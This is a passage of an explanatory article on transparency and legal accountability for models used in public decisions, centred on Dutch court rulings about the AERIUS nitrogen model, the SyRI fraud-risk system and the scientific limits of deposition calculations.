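# Transparency and accountability for algorithms and simulation models in public administration

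## Models in public decisions and the ways of opening them to scrutiny

Public authorities use calculations to make many decisions, such as whether a farm may expand, who receives a housing benefit, which claims to inspect, and whether a health service will pay for a medicine. Transparency means that people outside the authority can find out how such a calculation works. Accountability means that the authority has to justify the result and correct it if it is wrong. Administrative law had most of the tools for both long before governments used computers. Software has made both more important, because a single number that a modeller chose years ago can determine the outcome of thousands of cases, and the official who signs the decision may not know where that number came from.

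The calculations used in public decisions range from small spreadsheets to simulations of the atmosphere. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's manual for government analysts, calls all of them models, meaning tools for studying or understanding a part of the real world, which often turn data and assumptions into numerical estimates. In 2013, the UK government's *Review of quality assurance* found departments using hundreds of models to influence policy.

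### Four kinds of model

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, such as an income limit, to each case. Speed cameras with automatic fines are among the simplest examples. The software compares the measured speed with the limit and sends a ticket to the registered owner. Systems for loans and benefits work on the same principle but need more conditions. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, cite Norway, which has automated more than 70% of applications to its state student loan fund and most applications for housing benefit. They credit pre-programmed rules with treating like cases alike when many officials handle a large number of claims. But they call it an illusion that the result is beyond doubt, because someone had to choose an interpretation of the law before it could be programmed.

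A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a case is to have some feature, such as fraud. Authorities use it to choose whom to check. A benefits office that can inspect one claim in a hundred may start with the highest scores, and the Italian energy regulator ARERA uses AI tools in a similar way to pick the companies it scrutinises. A high score leads to an inspection even though it proves nothing about the claim. If inspectors watched one group more closely in the past, data from those inspections will raise that group's scores.

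Analysts estimate a statistical model's parameters from data on past cases and then apply the model to new ones. During the pandemic, British health authorities used one called QCOVID to identify people to add to the list of those advised to shield from infection. QCOVID produced risk scores for individuals, but statistical models can also produce forecasts that aren't about individuals, such as next month's house prices.

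A simulation model is a set of equations used to calculate what would happen under stated conditions. Permit decisions often need one, because nobody can measure the pollution from an unbuilt factory. In England, the Environment Agency's *Air emissions risk assessment for your environmental permit* describes software that tracks a substance through the atmosphere until it reaches the ground. Applicants must have this "detailed modelling" done for any emission that a simpler calculation does not show to be insignificant.

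With the speeding ticket, the software's output is the decision. More often, an official receives the output and then decides. *The Administration and You* (2024), the Council of Europe's handbook of administrative law, recommends that authorities generally avoid full automation where the law leaves them a choice between several outcomes, and it holds the authority responsible for the decision either way. The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an official with sixty files to finish may simply follow the score on the screen, a habit called automation bias. Galetta and Hofmann warn of a trompe-l'oeil effect here, and advise looking past the human signature at how the procedure produces its outcomes. This matters legally because people can usually challenge only the final decision in court, and a score or simulation may have shaped that decision months earlier.

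### An invented permit

In an invented example, a farmer applies for a permit to build a barn near a nature reserve. The authority refuses any permit that would bring more than 1 unit of pollution to the reserve. Its model multiplies the barn's emission of 100 units by a transfer factor, which represents the share of the emission that reaches the reserve. With a factor of 0.008, the result is 0.8 units and the farmer gets her permit, but with a factor of 0.012, the result is 1.2 units and the authority refuses.

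The transfer factor is a parameter, a number fixed inside the model that affects its results. The emission is an input because it differs from farm to farm. The parameter rests on assumptions that the modeller has not established for this barn, for instance that the wind blows as it does in an average year. The Government Analysis Function recommends that analysts keep a log of assumptions, recording the effect and reliability of each, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off.

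Uncertainty is what remains unknown after the modeller has done the work. If the measurements show only that the factor lies between 0.008 and 0.012, the farmer's result lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and science alone does not determine whether to grant the permit. An authority that wants to be sure of protecting the reserve will use 0.012, while one that wants to refuse only when it is sure of harm will use 0.008. Either choice is a policy decision, although the chosen factor looks like a measurement in the software.

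Validation means comparing a model's results with measurements or known outcomes. Here it would mean placing instruments in reserves near existing barns and checking whether their readings match the model's figures. The Government Analysis Function uses "validation" more broadly, for any check that an analysis suits its purpose, and "verification" for the check that analysts built it to specification. Verification is meant to find errors such as 0.008 mistyped as 0.08, while validation tests whether a correctly typed 0.008 matches the air over real reserves.

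A model is fit for purpose if it is accurate enough for a particular use. A barn with an emission of 20 scores 0.16 or 0.24, depending on which factor is right, and gets a permit in both cases. A barn with an emission of 200 scores 1.6 or 2.4 and fails in both. The choice of factor changes the outcome only for emissions between about 83 and 125, and in that range the model is too coarse to decide individual permits. It might still be accurate enough to estimate the total load on all reserves in a province, if its errors are as often too high as too low and so roughly cancel. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, uses the term "application niche" for the conditions under which the use of a model is scientifically defensible.

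In England, the Environment Agency offers applicants a simple tool that estimates air pollution by multiplying a release rate by a dispersion factor. Its estimates are deliberately worst-case, since it assumes a constant emission rate over the year and ignores the rise of the plume above the chimney. If the estimated long-term contribution of a substance is below 1% of the environmental standard and the short-term contribution is below 10%, the applicant need not assess that substance further. A crude model is adequate for clearing such cases because it is designed to overestimate. If a substance fails both this test and a second one that takes existing pollution into account, the applicant must use detailed modelling, usually by a paid consultant.

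### What the farmer learns from each level of disclosure

Suppose the authority has used 0.012 and refused. If the farmer learns only that a model exists, all she knows is what to ask about. That is still better than a letter attributing the refusal to "an assessment". An algorithm register, a public list of the tools that authorities use, provides at least this much information.

A statement of the model's purpose and limits gives the farmer a first argument. *Guidance for Models* (2022), from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the British statistics watchdog, recommends explanatory material on what a model should and should not be used for. If the farmer reads that the modellers designed the model to estimate provincial totals, she can object to its use on one barn before she has seen any numbers.

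She can redo the calculation if she has the parameters, and challenge it if she also knows which alternatives the modellers rejected. Suppose they rejected a figure of 0.008 because the measurements behind it came only from flat, open country. If her barn stands in such country, that figure may be the right one for her, but she could not have known that from 0.012 alone. Litigation over the Dutch nitrogen model concerned disclosure of this kind.

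The Environment Agency publishes its parameters, which can greatly affect the result. If a chimney is less than two and a half times as high as the tallest building nearby, the applicant subtracts the building's height from the chimney's and multiplies the difference by 1.66 to get the effective height. A 20-metre chimney beside a 14-metre building therefore has an effective height of about 10 metres. The long-term dispersion factor is 32 at that height, compared with 4.6 at 20 metres, so the calculated pollution rises sevenfold. An applicant or neighbour can check every step with a pocket calculator.

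An individual explanation gives the farmer her own figures: an emission of 100, a factor of 0.012, a result of 1.2 and a limit of 1. She may then notice that the authority counted animals she sold last year, and that her true emission is 80. The corrected result is 0.96, which entitles her to the permit without having to dispute the model. A general description of the model would not have revealed the mistake. The Council of Europe therefore holds that the reasons for a decision should cover both the logic of the algorithm and the decision in the specific case, and that a generic account of how the algorithm works is not adequate.

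An executable model is a working copy that lets others change the inputs and rerun the calculation. The farmer can try smaller barns until she finds that an emission of 83 passes and 84 does not. She can also divide any result by its emission to recover the factor, even if the authority has not published it. This works because the invented model has one parameter. A real simulation may have thousands, and the copy is then useful mainly for testing which inputs affect the result and whether they change it in a direction that makes sense.

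Source code, the program text that determines what software does, can reveal differences between a model's documentation and its behaviour. For example, the manual might give a factor of 0.008 for a particular soil type, while the program uses 0.012 whenever the soil field is left blank. No other level of disclosure would show the cause of the discrepancy so directly. The code does not show why the modellers preferred one factor to another, or whether either matches measurements. Spain published the code of its contact-tracing app Radar Covid in September 2020, four days after more than 200 academics had called for full transparency. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) reports that some researchers then said the release was only a first step.

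When a machine-learning program has built its own rules from data, its developers may be unable to trace how it reached a result. The Office for Statistics Regulation therefore distinguishes explainability, which means being able to work through the model stage by stage, from interpretability, which means having good assurance that the model behaves as expected. That assurance can come, for example, from changing the inputs many times and checking the outputs. The regulator considers it enough for a rating of household energy use that leads only to advice, but expects a full explanation for a health rating that affects access to medical services.

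### The legal routes

The farmer does not have to depend on the authority's goodwill, because the duty to give reasons obliges an authority to state the facts and rules on which a decision rests. *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe* (della Cananea and Parona, 2024) finds that this duty and the right to be heard seem to prevail everywhere in Europe, despite the differences between national laws. In the permit case, adequate reasons would include the limit, the emission and the result. Disputes about models tend to begin over whether the reasons must also include the origin of the factor.

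A freedom-of-information request asks an authority for documents it holds. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena cite a UNESCO count of 114 countries and territories that guarantee such access in some form. The person asking usually needs no connection to a decision, so people other than the applicant can make a request. Had the authority used a factor of 0.008 and granted the permit, a neighbour who cares about the reserve would have received no letter and no reasons, but could still have asked for the study behind the factor. The weakness is that the answer may come too late. If the farmer has six weeks to object and the answer takes eight, she must object without the documents.

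An internal objection asks the authority itself, or a body above it, to reconsider the decision. It costs little and suits errors such as the miscounted animals. It is less effective against a disputed parameter if the second official runs the same software with the same factor. The Council of Europe asks reviewing officials to assess the machine's result thoroughly for themselves. The next step is review by a court. SIGMA's *Adequacy of the law(s) on administrative procedures to ensure good administration*, a checklist from a joint initiative of the OECD and the European Union, includes a right of appeal to a higher administrative body or directly to the courts. Judges check whether the authority followed the law and can justify the transfer factor it used, and they can annul the refusal if it cannot, but they do not normally choose a factor themselves. To challenge the factor, the farmer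 needs the parameters and the reasons for them, so her chances in court depend on how much of this she has obtained beforehand.

### Reasons for keeping models closed

Authorities regularly give several reasons for not disclosing their models. They usually cite trade secrecy first, arguing that a company developed the model and that publishing it would hand the company's work to competitors. The Government Analysis Function recommends that British departments publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but it lets them omit models for reasons of commercial interest, national security or policy still in development.

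The security objection to disclosure is that attackers could use the code. In 2019 a citizen of El Salvador asked for the source code of the health ministry's computer systems. The country's access-to-information institute ruled that disclosure could make the state vulnerable and closed all 49 systems to the public for seven years. Privacy objections apply more to data than to formulas. For example, publishing a transfer factor reveals nothing about anyone, but the records that modellers used to test it may show how many animals each farmer in the district keeps.

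Gaming means that people who know the rules adjust to them. The Government Analysis Function allows departments to withhold a model if knowing about it might change how people behave. In the permit case, a farmer who learns that 83 is the highest emission that passes may build a smaller barn, which serves the limit's purpose. She may instead report 83 and emit 100, which only an inspection would reveal. Gaming is a greater concern with a risk score, because a claimant who knows which answer lowers the score may be able to change that answer without changing anything else.

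Opening a model to scrutiny also takes work. The same few analysts who maintain the model often have to write the explanations, annotate the code, remove personal data and answer requests, and the Office for Statistics Regulation notes that organisations regularly underestimate what maintenance alone will take. But publication might also save work. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena suggest that an agency facing hundreds of requests about a subsidy system could cut them sharply by publishing the answers once, though in 2024 they knew of no authority that had done so for an algorithm.

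## The duty to publish the assumptions of the Dutch nitrogen model

In 2017 Dutch judges decided a dispute much like the invented one, except that the farmers already had their permits and a group of conservation volunteers wanted to see the figures behind them. The judges ruled that the ministers responsible for the model had to publish its assumptions without waiting for a request.

### Permits under the nitrogen programme

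Manure, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds into the air. When these compounds settle, they fertilise and acidify the soil, and too much of them damages habitats such as raised bog. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, an authority may permit a project that could harm a protected site only once it is certain that the project will not harm the site. Nitrogen overloaded 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in the European network Natura 2000, so a new barn or road could need a study of several sites, some far away. The studies were complex and expensive, and permits stalled.

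In July 2015 the national government replaced these separate studies with a single one for a six-year programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof or PAS. The government reasoned that nitrogen deposition was already falling and would fall faster with extra measures, such as cleaner barns and better techniques for spreading manure. It concluded that it could allocate part of this reduction to new projects, as "room" for additional deposition, without making the sites worse off. An applicant who obtained some of this room could rely on the national study and did not need her own.

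The programme ran on a software package called AERIUS. One module, Calculator, estimates how much nitrogen from a given source, such as a barn with a certain number of cows, comes down on each protected site, in moles per hectare per year. A mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. The law required applicants to use Calculator, and its result determined which procedure they followed. A farm that added no more than 0.05 moles to any site needed no permission. A farm that added up to 1 mole normally had only to notify the authority. Above 1 mole it needed a permit, and any increase had to be given a share of the room for extra deposition. A second module, Register, tracked how much room was left. The third, Monitor, forecast the deposition on each hectare of the sites, and these forecasts determined how much room there was to hand out. By the end of 2016, farmers, builders and others had submitted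 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

### What the volunteers could not check

The Werkgroep Behoud de Peel is a foundation whose volunteers dam old drainage ditches and cut down birches in the Peel, a bog landscape in the south of the Netherlands. It appealed against six permits that the province of Noord-Brabant had granted to farms in December 2015. One of them allowed a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add as much as 2.99 moles of nitrogen to a Peel reserve. The Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for such disputes, ruled on all six permits on 17 May 2017 in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017).

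AERIUS was already fairly open. Anyone could run it on a public website, where the government had also published 190 factsheets on its methods and data. The volunteers could calculate the deposition from any barn, but they could not check whether there was really room for that barn, because this depended on forecasts and safety margins that the government had not explained in the software or the factsheets.

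The government expected average deposition to fall from 1,830 moles in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020, and attributed 245 moles of that drop to existing policies rather than the programme. Measurements cast doubt on this forecast. The concentration of ammonia, the nitrogen compound that manure gives off, had not fallen since 2000 and even seemed to be rising, although calculated emissions had kept going down. The province answered that the forecast allowed for this, but the judges found nothing in the documents that explained how.

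The extra measures raised a similar problem. An expert at the national statistics office had calculated that they would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020. The ministers counted on only 6.4 and released half of that as room. The largest item was an agreement with farming organisations about feed and farm management, which relied on voluntary action by farmers and could not be enforced in court. It accounted for most of the difference, since the statistics office expected 9.5 kilotonnes from it and the ministers counted on 3. Without the assumptions behind these two figures, neither the volunteers nor the judges could tell whether the ministers' estimate was cautious or optimistic.

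Officials never published the calculation supporting the threshold of 0.05 moles, an amount so small that experts later disputed whether a model can calculate it at all. They had added up the expected effect of all projects below the threshold and arrived at less than 4 moles on 95% of the sites and at most 7 on the rest. They cited the size and complexity of the data files as the reason for not publishing, and instead explained the calculation orally in July 2016 at a meeting attended by the court's expert advisers. The volunteers were not invited, and the slides from the meeting did not contain the calculation either.

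The judges concluded that a partly automated decision can become a "black box" for the people who want to contest it. Unlike the authority, the objectors cannot find out why the model gives its result, so the two sides are unequal in court. Without the threshold calculation, the judges themselves could not assess whether the national study covered the small projects. They therefore required the ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in time, in an accessible form and on their own initiative. Others must be able to assess this material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons.

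The duty fell on the ministers, although the province was the defendant. Provincial officials had signed the permits and had to defend forecasts they had not made.

Openness did not help with every objection, including the volunteers' argument that the government had no scientific basis for assuming economic growth of 2.5% a year. The judges rejected the suggestion that this might be too low, because a public report by the RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, described 2.5% as an upper estimate and the volunteers had offered no evidence against it. But they faulted the ministers for calling the figure a buffer without stating what growth they expected, since nobody could then tell how large the buffer was.

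The court ordered the ministers to release the threshold calculation and to justify the trend and the margins. It thought they could probably repair these defects, if necessary by allocating less room. Meanwhile it asked the EU's Court of Justice questions about the programme and left the six permits in force at the holders' own risk. About 200 similar cases before the same court had to wait. Most legal commentary dealt with the European questions, and Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, criticised the journals for ignoring the part of the ruling about publication.

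In March 2018, in a further ruling on one of the six permits, the Raad van State (2018) repeated that several of the choices needed more support. The RIVM, which took over managing AERIUS in 2015 and 2016, gave the public a general assurance, reporting that the software processes emissions and models deposition correctly, with no unexplained differences from the institute's other air-quality systems. This agreement is evidence against programming errors, but it does not show whether 3 kilotonnes was a prudent estimate of what farmers would do voluntarily, which is the kind of question the judges had asked. The programme ended in May 2019 for a different reason. After the European court had replied, the Raad van State ruled that authorities could no longer base permits on the programme because it did not provide the certainty in advance that the Habitats Directive requires.

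### What the state must publish unasked

The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201602958/1/R6* (2018), a ruling of 18 July on a new motorway and tunnel west of Rotterdam, sets out the duty in more detail. After the 2017 ruling, the infrastructure minister had added a new nitrogen study so that the project would not have to wait for the European court. The study used AERIUS Calculator to estimate the nitrogen deposition from traffic. Natuurmonumenten, a nature conservation society, argued that the minister should have published all the data entered into the program, even if they filled hundreds of pages.

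The judges distinguished two kinds of data. Customised data are what the user enters for a particular project: the road sections, the number of vehicles of each type, the congestion and the speed limit. Standard data are the same for every user, such as the map of habitats, the background deposition and the built-in equations for how pollution spreads. The minister must make clear in the decision, unprompted, which choices he made about the customised data, but he has to supply the full tables and the standard data only on request. Objectors must ask in good time and, where possible, specify what they want.

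The minister passed this test. His study named the traffic model and the monitoring data that he had used, and a separate traffic report gave the expected effect for each road. One appendix to that report identified road sections only by number, and the objectors said they could not tell which roads these were. The judges compared the tables and concluded that section 22 had to be the new motorway, because it had no traffic in the scenario without the project. They conceded that names would have been clearer but found the minister's reasons adequate.

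The complete input came to about 1,500 pages of maps and tables. The minister submitted it six days before the hearing, which was too late under the rules of procedure, and the judges excluded it from the case because of its size. Natuurmonumenten had made clear only ten days earlier that it wanted the data in the form in which his staff had entered them, so the judges did not blame him, and they rejected the objection.

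The duty was now lighter than the word "fully" had implied in 2017. Under the new division, authorities no longer have to attach the same national maps to every decision, and objectors have a right to usable data. However, objectors bear the risk of asking too late or too vaguely for files they have never seen.

### SyRI and the choice of court

The nitrogen objectors could at least run the model, whereas people whom the government screened with SyRI (System Risk Indication) had no comparable access. SyRI combined large amounts of data to estimate who was likely to commit social security fraud, without any concrete suspicion against them. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour to it.

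On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled, in a case brought by civil society organisations, that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, a June 2020 interview with the constitutional lawyer Jurgen Goossens, summarises the reasoning. The court found that the government had given too little insight into how the risk model worked and how officials used it, and had offered no safeguards to make up for this. Citizens therefore could not check whether the system discriminated unintentionally. The judges did not need to establish that it had done so.

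A civil court decided this case, while the nitrogen cases went to an administrative court. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a chapter on Dutch automated decisions, traces the split to the definition of a decision in the General Administrative Law Act. Administrative courts hear appeals against decisions, which are written acts by which an authority changes someone's legal position. A permit is a decision, but choosing or using a piece of software is not. Administrative courts generally may not review a regulation directly either, though they may examine it when someone appeals against a decision that rests on it. Anyone who wants to challenge the system itself, or the Act of Parliament behind it, has to go to a civil court, as do organisations that bring a class action.

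SyRI could hardly have reached an administrative court as a system, because a risk score led at most to an investigation, so a person with a high score had no decision to appeal against. The civil claim let organisations challenge the whole scheme at once, and the judgment deprived the legislation behind SyRI of effect for everyone. The Peel volunteers had to start from six particular permits, and the judges examined the national programme only as the basis for those permits. But the judges examined individual figures closely, with the help of experts. Verboeket and van den Brink note that a single automated process can come before both administrative and civil courts.

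### Models as expert advice

Dutch administrative judges often rule on technical matters they have not mastered, and they rely on experts to do so. An authority may adopt an expert's report if it has checked that the expert worked carefully and that the conclusions follow from the findings. An objector then has to give concrete reasons for doubt, often in a second expert's report, and the judge can appoint an independent expert. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans ask, in the title of a 2019 essay cited by Verboeket and van den Brink, whether a "black box" decision rests on an expert's advice or on an algorithm. If an algorithm is like expert advice, a judge can review a model without understanding its equations, by asking whether the authority checked it and whether the objector has raised a serious doubt.

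In the motorway case the Raad van State took a similar approach to the traffic model. Opponents argued that a toll would keep drivers away and make the road pointless. The judges answered that every model simplifies reality, but is invalid only if its results depart too far from what one can reasonably expect. The model already included the toll. In its forecast, the toll deterred 32,000 vehicles a day and left 68,000 cars and 8,000 lorries. The opponents had not shown these figures to be implausible, so they lost.

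The comparison with an expert is imperfect, because an expert writes a report for one case and can answer questions about it at the hearing, while the official who uses a model may be unable to explain it. In the Tilburg interview, Goossens said of AERIUS that "the Minister herself could not explain the system". That overstates the 2017 ruling, since the government had described the software at length and the judges objected to gaps in the support for particular forecasts and margins. But a second expert would have needed the working notes behind those forecasts and margins to check them. If judges are to treat models as expert advice, the government has to publish the assumptions so that other experts can give a second opinion.

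A second opinion also costs money and can fail to test the assumptions behind the decision. In the motorway case, Natuurmonumenten commissioned the research firm CE Delft to rerun the traffic calculations with newer growth scenarios. CE Delft found it conceivable that the road's costs would exceed its benefits. But it had run only the high-growth scenario, while the minister had based the need for the road on the low-growth one, and the judges set the report aside.

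The duty to publish can help ordinary citizens even if they cannot read what the state publishes, because the 2017 wording allows objectors to have someone else assess the data. Few people could find an error in 1,500 pages of input tables, and even a conservation society had trouble matching road numbers. The Peel volunteers came to the hearing with one legal adviser and won on most of their complaints about missing support. The foundation that advises Dutch courts on environmental cases wrote a report, and four experts appeared at the hearing. One capable reader can also help many others, because thousands of permits relied on the same assumptions.

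The volunteers' most damaging argument, that ammonia concentrations in the air had stopped falling, came from public measurements and a report by a government planning agency, not from the files on the model. This suggests a further limit to publishing a model's assumptions. Outsiders can see what the modellers assumed, but they need independent measurements to check whether those assumptions are right.

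The replies are weaker for a single farmer or benefit claimant without an organisation behind her. Verboeket and van den Brink read the case law as requiring authorities to explain automated decisions to the people affected, as well as to be technically transparent. Goossens wants a right to have a person review the decision at the objection stage and justify it. He also notes that a judge reviewing a decision by a self-learning system needs to know which rule the system applied at the time and to which data, so the authority has to store both for every decision that someone might contest.

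The duty has not been written into the General Administrative Law Act. In 2026 Verboeket and van den Brink still described it as case law, resting on the general duties to give reasons and to prepare decisions with care. Because it rests on general principles, it can apply beyond nitrogen, and Verboeket and van den Brink also cite rulings by the Supreme Court and the highest social security court in support of it. The government has chosen to issue guidelines first and consider legislation later. One newer statute goes further for partnerships of public and private bodies that pool data, for example to fight organised crime. They must explain the patterns and indicators they use in a way that the public can follow, and they may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace. Elsewhere, an authority can still ask a court to keep documents confidential for compelling reasons, though not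 documents that the Open Government Act obliges it to make public.

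## Which calculations the Dutch nitrogen model is fit for

The 2017 ruling on disclosure gave outsiders a right to see the assumptions behind AERIUS, but people who have read them can still disagree about what the model is good for. Since 2020 the dispute has centred on two cutoffs in AERIUS Calculator, which are public and help determine who needs a permit. The Calculator stops calculating 25 km from the source, and it treats any result below 0.005 moles per hectare per year as zero.

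### How AERIUS calculates deposition

Calculator combines two simulation models, which the judges of the Raad van State described in a ruling of 5 April 2023 (annotated in Valkering, 2023). The main one, OPS (from the Dutch for "operational priority substances"), simulates how a pollutant spreads through the air and how much of it lands on each hectare. Some of the nitrogen comes down with rain, and plants and soil take up the rest directly from the air. The result depends on the type and size of the source, the weather, the roughness of the terrain and the distance to the reserve.

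Close to the source, OPS works as a Gaussian plume model. The pollution drifts downwind in a widening plume, with the highest concentration along the centre line. The modellers assume that the weather stays the same, which in the Netherlands holds for about an hour. In that time the air travels 10 to 25 km. Farther out, OPS gradually switches to a trajectory model, which follows the air in steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so errors accumulate.

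SRM2 ("standard calculation method 2") is for road traffic and works up to 5 km from the road. It accounts for factors that OPS leaves out, such as noise barriers, the height of the road and the turbulence behind moving vehicles, and researchers have checked it against roadside measurements far more often than OPS. SRM2 calculates concentrations in the air. To convert these to deposition, Calculator subtracts the nitrogen already deposited on the way and multiplies the rest by a deposition velocity, a measure of how fast soil and plants take the substance out of the air. Since January 2022, Calculator has used SRM2 for the first 5 km from a road and OPS from 5 to 25 km. It uses only OPS for barns, factories and all other sources.

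Calculator rounds its results to hundredths of a mole, so anything below 0.005 moles, or 0.07 grams of nitrogen per hectare per year, becomes zero. In its advice to the agriculture minister, the Raad van State (2025) says that the limit takes account of the available computing power and that the government kept it as low as possible so that no permit would add nitrogen to an overloaded reserve.

Two consultancies, Apollon and Geetacs, noticed that OPS calculated about twice as much deposition as SRM2 on average for the same road. They raised this several times, including in 2017 and 2019, with the RIVM, the institute that manages AERIUS, and with TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The RIVM later acknowledged that the results differed by a factor of 1.8 on average. One problem was that OPS assumed too much nitrogen dioxide in the air near a road, which has little effect on national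 totals but matters for a single road. A version released in January 2023 improved both models, and its results within 5 km of a road are often higher than before. The minister told the judges that for a long time the researchers knew what they had to investigate but not how. Access to the calculations let outsiders find the discrepancy, but more than three years passed between their 2019 complaint and the new version.

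The finding did not help the objectors in court. An authority may rely on the version of AERIUS available when it decides, unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that version. The judges did not accept the gap between the models as such a reason, and noted that only SRM2 accounted for the features of the road.

### The same software for a new use

While the nitrogen programme ran, officials mainly needed AERIUS to calculate each project's demand for room by the same method as the national stock of room. Precision about a single farm mattered less, because the national study had already assessed the total. After the programme ended in 2019, every project again needed its own assessment. Officials kept using AERIUS, but they now needed to know how much nitrogen one barn would deposit on one hectare.

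In June 2020 a government advisory committee chaired by Mr Hordijk concluded, in *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* ("measure more, calculate more robustly"), that Calculator was not fit for purpose for granting permits. The committee found that policy demanded more detail than the scientific uncertainty about deposition on a small area justified, and that the use of different models treated sectors unequally. At the time, the calculation for a road stopped at 5 km, while the one for a farm had no maximum distance. The committee thought that science and policy had become entangled, with officials calculating in great detail because the software allowed it, without considering whether the detail reflected reality.

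Yet the committee defended the limit of 0.005 moles as a policy rule. It acknowledged that the uncertainty in the calculation was much larger than that, but feared that many small extra emissions would add up to a large rise in deposition, and held that precaution required a strict limit for the time being.

### Why the calculation stops at 25 km

The 2023 ruling concerned the extension of the A15 motorway near Arnhem. In January 2021 the judges had found that the minister had not properly explained why the traffic calculation stopped at 5 km. That July the cabinet chose a 25 km limit for every type of source. The RIVM had identified no single distance at which a result can no longer be traced to its source, but offered technical considerations for choosing one. TNO developed these into three arguments.

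- The plume model assumes constant weather, so in Dutch conditions it is valid for at most about 25 km.
- Researchers have checked calculations for single sources against measurements only up to about 20 km.
- The uncertainty grows with distance and beyond 25 km exceeds a factor of 2, the usual scientific limit for such models. With a factor of 2, a calculated 1 mole may in reality be anything from half a mole to 2 moles.

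The objectors answered that researchers had validated OPS over long distances. Every year the RIVM compares its calculated national concentrations with measurements, and they agree well. The objectors argued that if the sum of all the contributions is right, the individual contributions are probably right too. TNO replied that random errors cancel out in a sum. Suppose the model calculates that a hundred farms each add 1 mole to a reserve, and each figure is typically off by half a mole in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total of 100 moles will typically be off by only about 5. We therefore learn little about any one farm from a measurement that confirms the total. So OPS can be fit for monitoring national deposition without being fit for attributing a distant deposit to one barn.

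The evidence for the exact figure was weak. Nearly all the validation studies of single sources covered about the first kilometre, and only one, of a tall source, went out to 15 or 20 km. All of them measured concentrations in the air, because measuring deposition from a single source is not feasible in practice. The foundation that advises Dutch courts on environmental cases concluded that the studies could equally have supported a different distance, or none at all, and that the choice was not based on any new scientific insight. The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret one page of a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

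The judges agreed with TNO. They were convinced that every model has a range outside which its results are unreliable, which the objectors no longer disputed by the time of the hearing. They also noted that Flanders, Denmark and the United Kingdom limit comparable models to between 10 and 20 km, so 25 km is comparatively long. Arthur Petersen of University College London, whom the minister had asked for an independent opinion, supported TNO's reasoning. He argued that science leaves no room for policymakers to choose to keep calculating with false certainty. The judges concluded that calculating up to 25 km identifies a project's effects according to the best scientific knowledge, as the Habitats Directive requires.

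Nitrogen still lands beyond 25 km. The minister for nature and nitrogen told parliament that the state is responsible for this nitrogen, as part of the total deposition that it must reduce through conservation measures (Minister voor Natuur en Stikstof, 2023). In a case about a single permit, no one can contest whether the state does enough. The objectors had pointed out that the limit favours traffic and industry, whose nitrogen oxides travel farther than the ammonia from farms. The judges agreed that sources differ in this way but thought the difference irrelevant to the model's range.

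### Attribution limits and exemptions

The 25 km limit did not change the minimum amount of 0.005 moles. In 2021, TNO and the RIVM had looked for both a maximum distance and a minimum amount, but had produced only the distance. Farmers and builders had good reason to want a higher minimum, since a project with a result of zero needs no nitrogen permit.

A minimum can be justified as a scientific limit on attribution or as a policy exemption. A scientific limit is the point below which researchers can no longer establish that the nitrogen on a hectare came from a particular source. It depends on the model and on measurement, so it should be the same for a healthy reserve and an overloaded one. A policy exemption frees small projects from the permit requirement even though an authority could attribute their nitrogen to them. The condition of the reserve matters a great deal for an exemption.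 Under European and Dutch case law, a government may adopt one only if it has first assessed the combined deposition of all the exempted projects. Any protective measures the assessment relies on must already be in place, and their benefits must be certain. The old programme's threshold of 0.05 moles was such an exemption.

For the minister, a scientific limit would therefore be much easier to defend than an exemption. The provinces commissioned TNO and the University of Amsterdam to look for one. In August 2024 the researchers reported that they had found no basis in atmospheric science for any specific limit, and they recommended field experiments to reduce the uncertainty first. They confirmed that the modelling in AERIUS meets international scientific standards, but said that the limited sensitivity of instruments makes small calculated amounts hard to check.

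Petersen went further and proposed a limit of 1 mole, two hundred times the existing limit of 0.005, for which he found no empirical basis. He inferred from studies of measuring equipment that instruments cannot reliably detect a deposition below roughly 10 moles. He set the limit ten times lower, which he considered safe for many years to come. Below 1 mole, he argued, nobody can distinguish a contribution from zero with enough certainty, or show that a given source caused it. He revised his opinion after other scientists reviewed it, but they did not agree with all of it.

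In March 2025 the agriculture minister asked the Raad van State whether a limit of 1 mole would be legally possible. Its advisory division, which is separate from its judges, replied in May 2025. It declined to take sides on the science but considered the proposal legally vulnerable. A deposit can exist, and can be estimated, even if no instrument can detect it, and here the advisers relied partly on the RIVM. In the RIVM's calculations, deposition is proportional to emission, so twice the emission gives twice the deposition, and the relative uncertainty is the same for large and small sources. If a barn adds 40 moles to a hectare, a barn on the same spot with a hundredth of the emission adds 0.4. If the first figure is uncertain by a factor of 2, so is the second, and the calculation does not become invalid anywhere between them. Petersen's position is strongest here, because no instrument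 can confirm that deposition stays proportional to emission for such small amounts.

The advisers also objected that a limit based on detection would shift whenever instruments improved, and that leaving out small contributions can only lead to an underestimate. They doubted that the ruling on the 25 km limit would help the minister, since the uncertainties within that distance are of a different kind from those beyond it. The RIVM, TNO and Petersen had all supplied arguments for a maximum distance, but TNO had found no grounds for a particular minimum amount, and the RIVM had criticised Petersen's first version. Judges might therefore treat the 1 mole minimum as a policy exemption, even if the minister called it something else, and strike it down because it had not been assessed beforehand.

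### Ten projects that round to zero

By January 2026 the government was considering a different form of the limit. Calculator would still compute small amounts internally but would round its results to whole moles, so anything below 0.5 would become zero. The environmental lawyer Chris Backes of Utrecht University and Petersen examined the legal position of this proposal in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (2026). They assumed that scientists broadly agree on the limit of 0.5 moles, without judging whether this is true. This is a large assumption, given the reviews of Petersen's earlier opinion and his own part in the debate.

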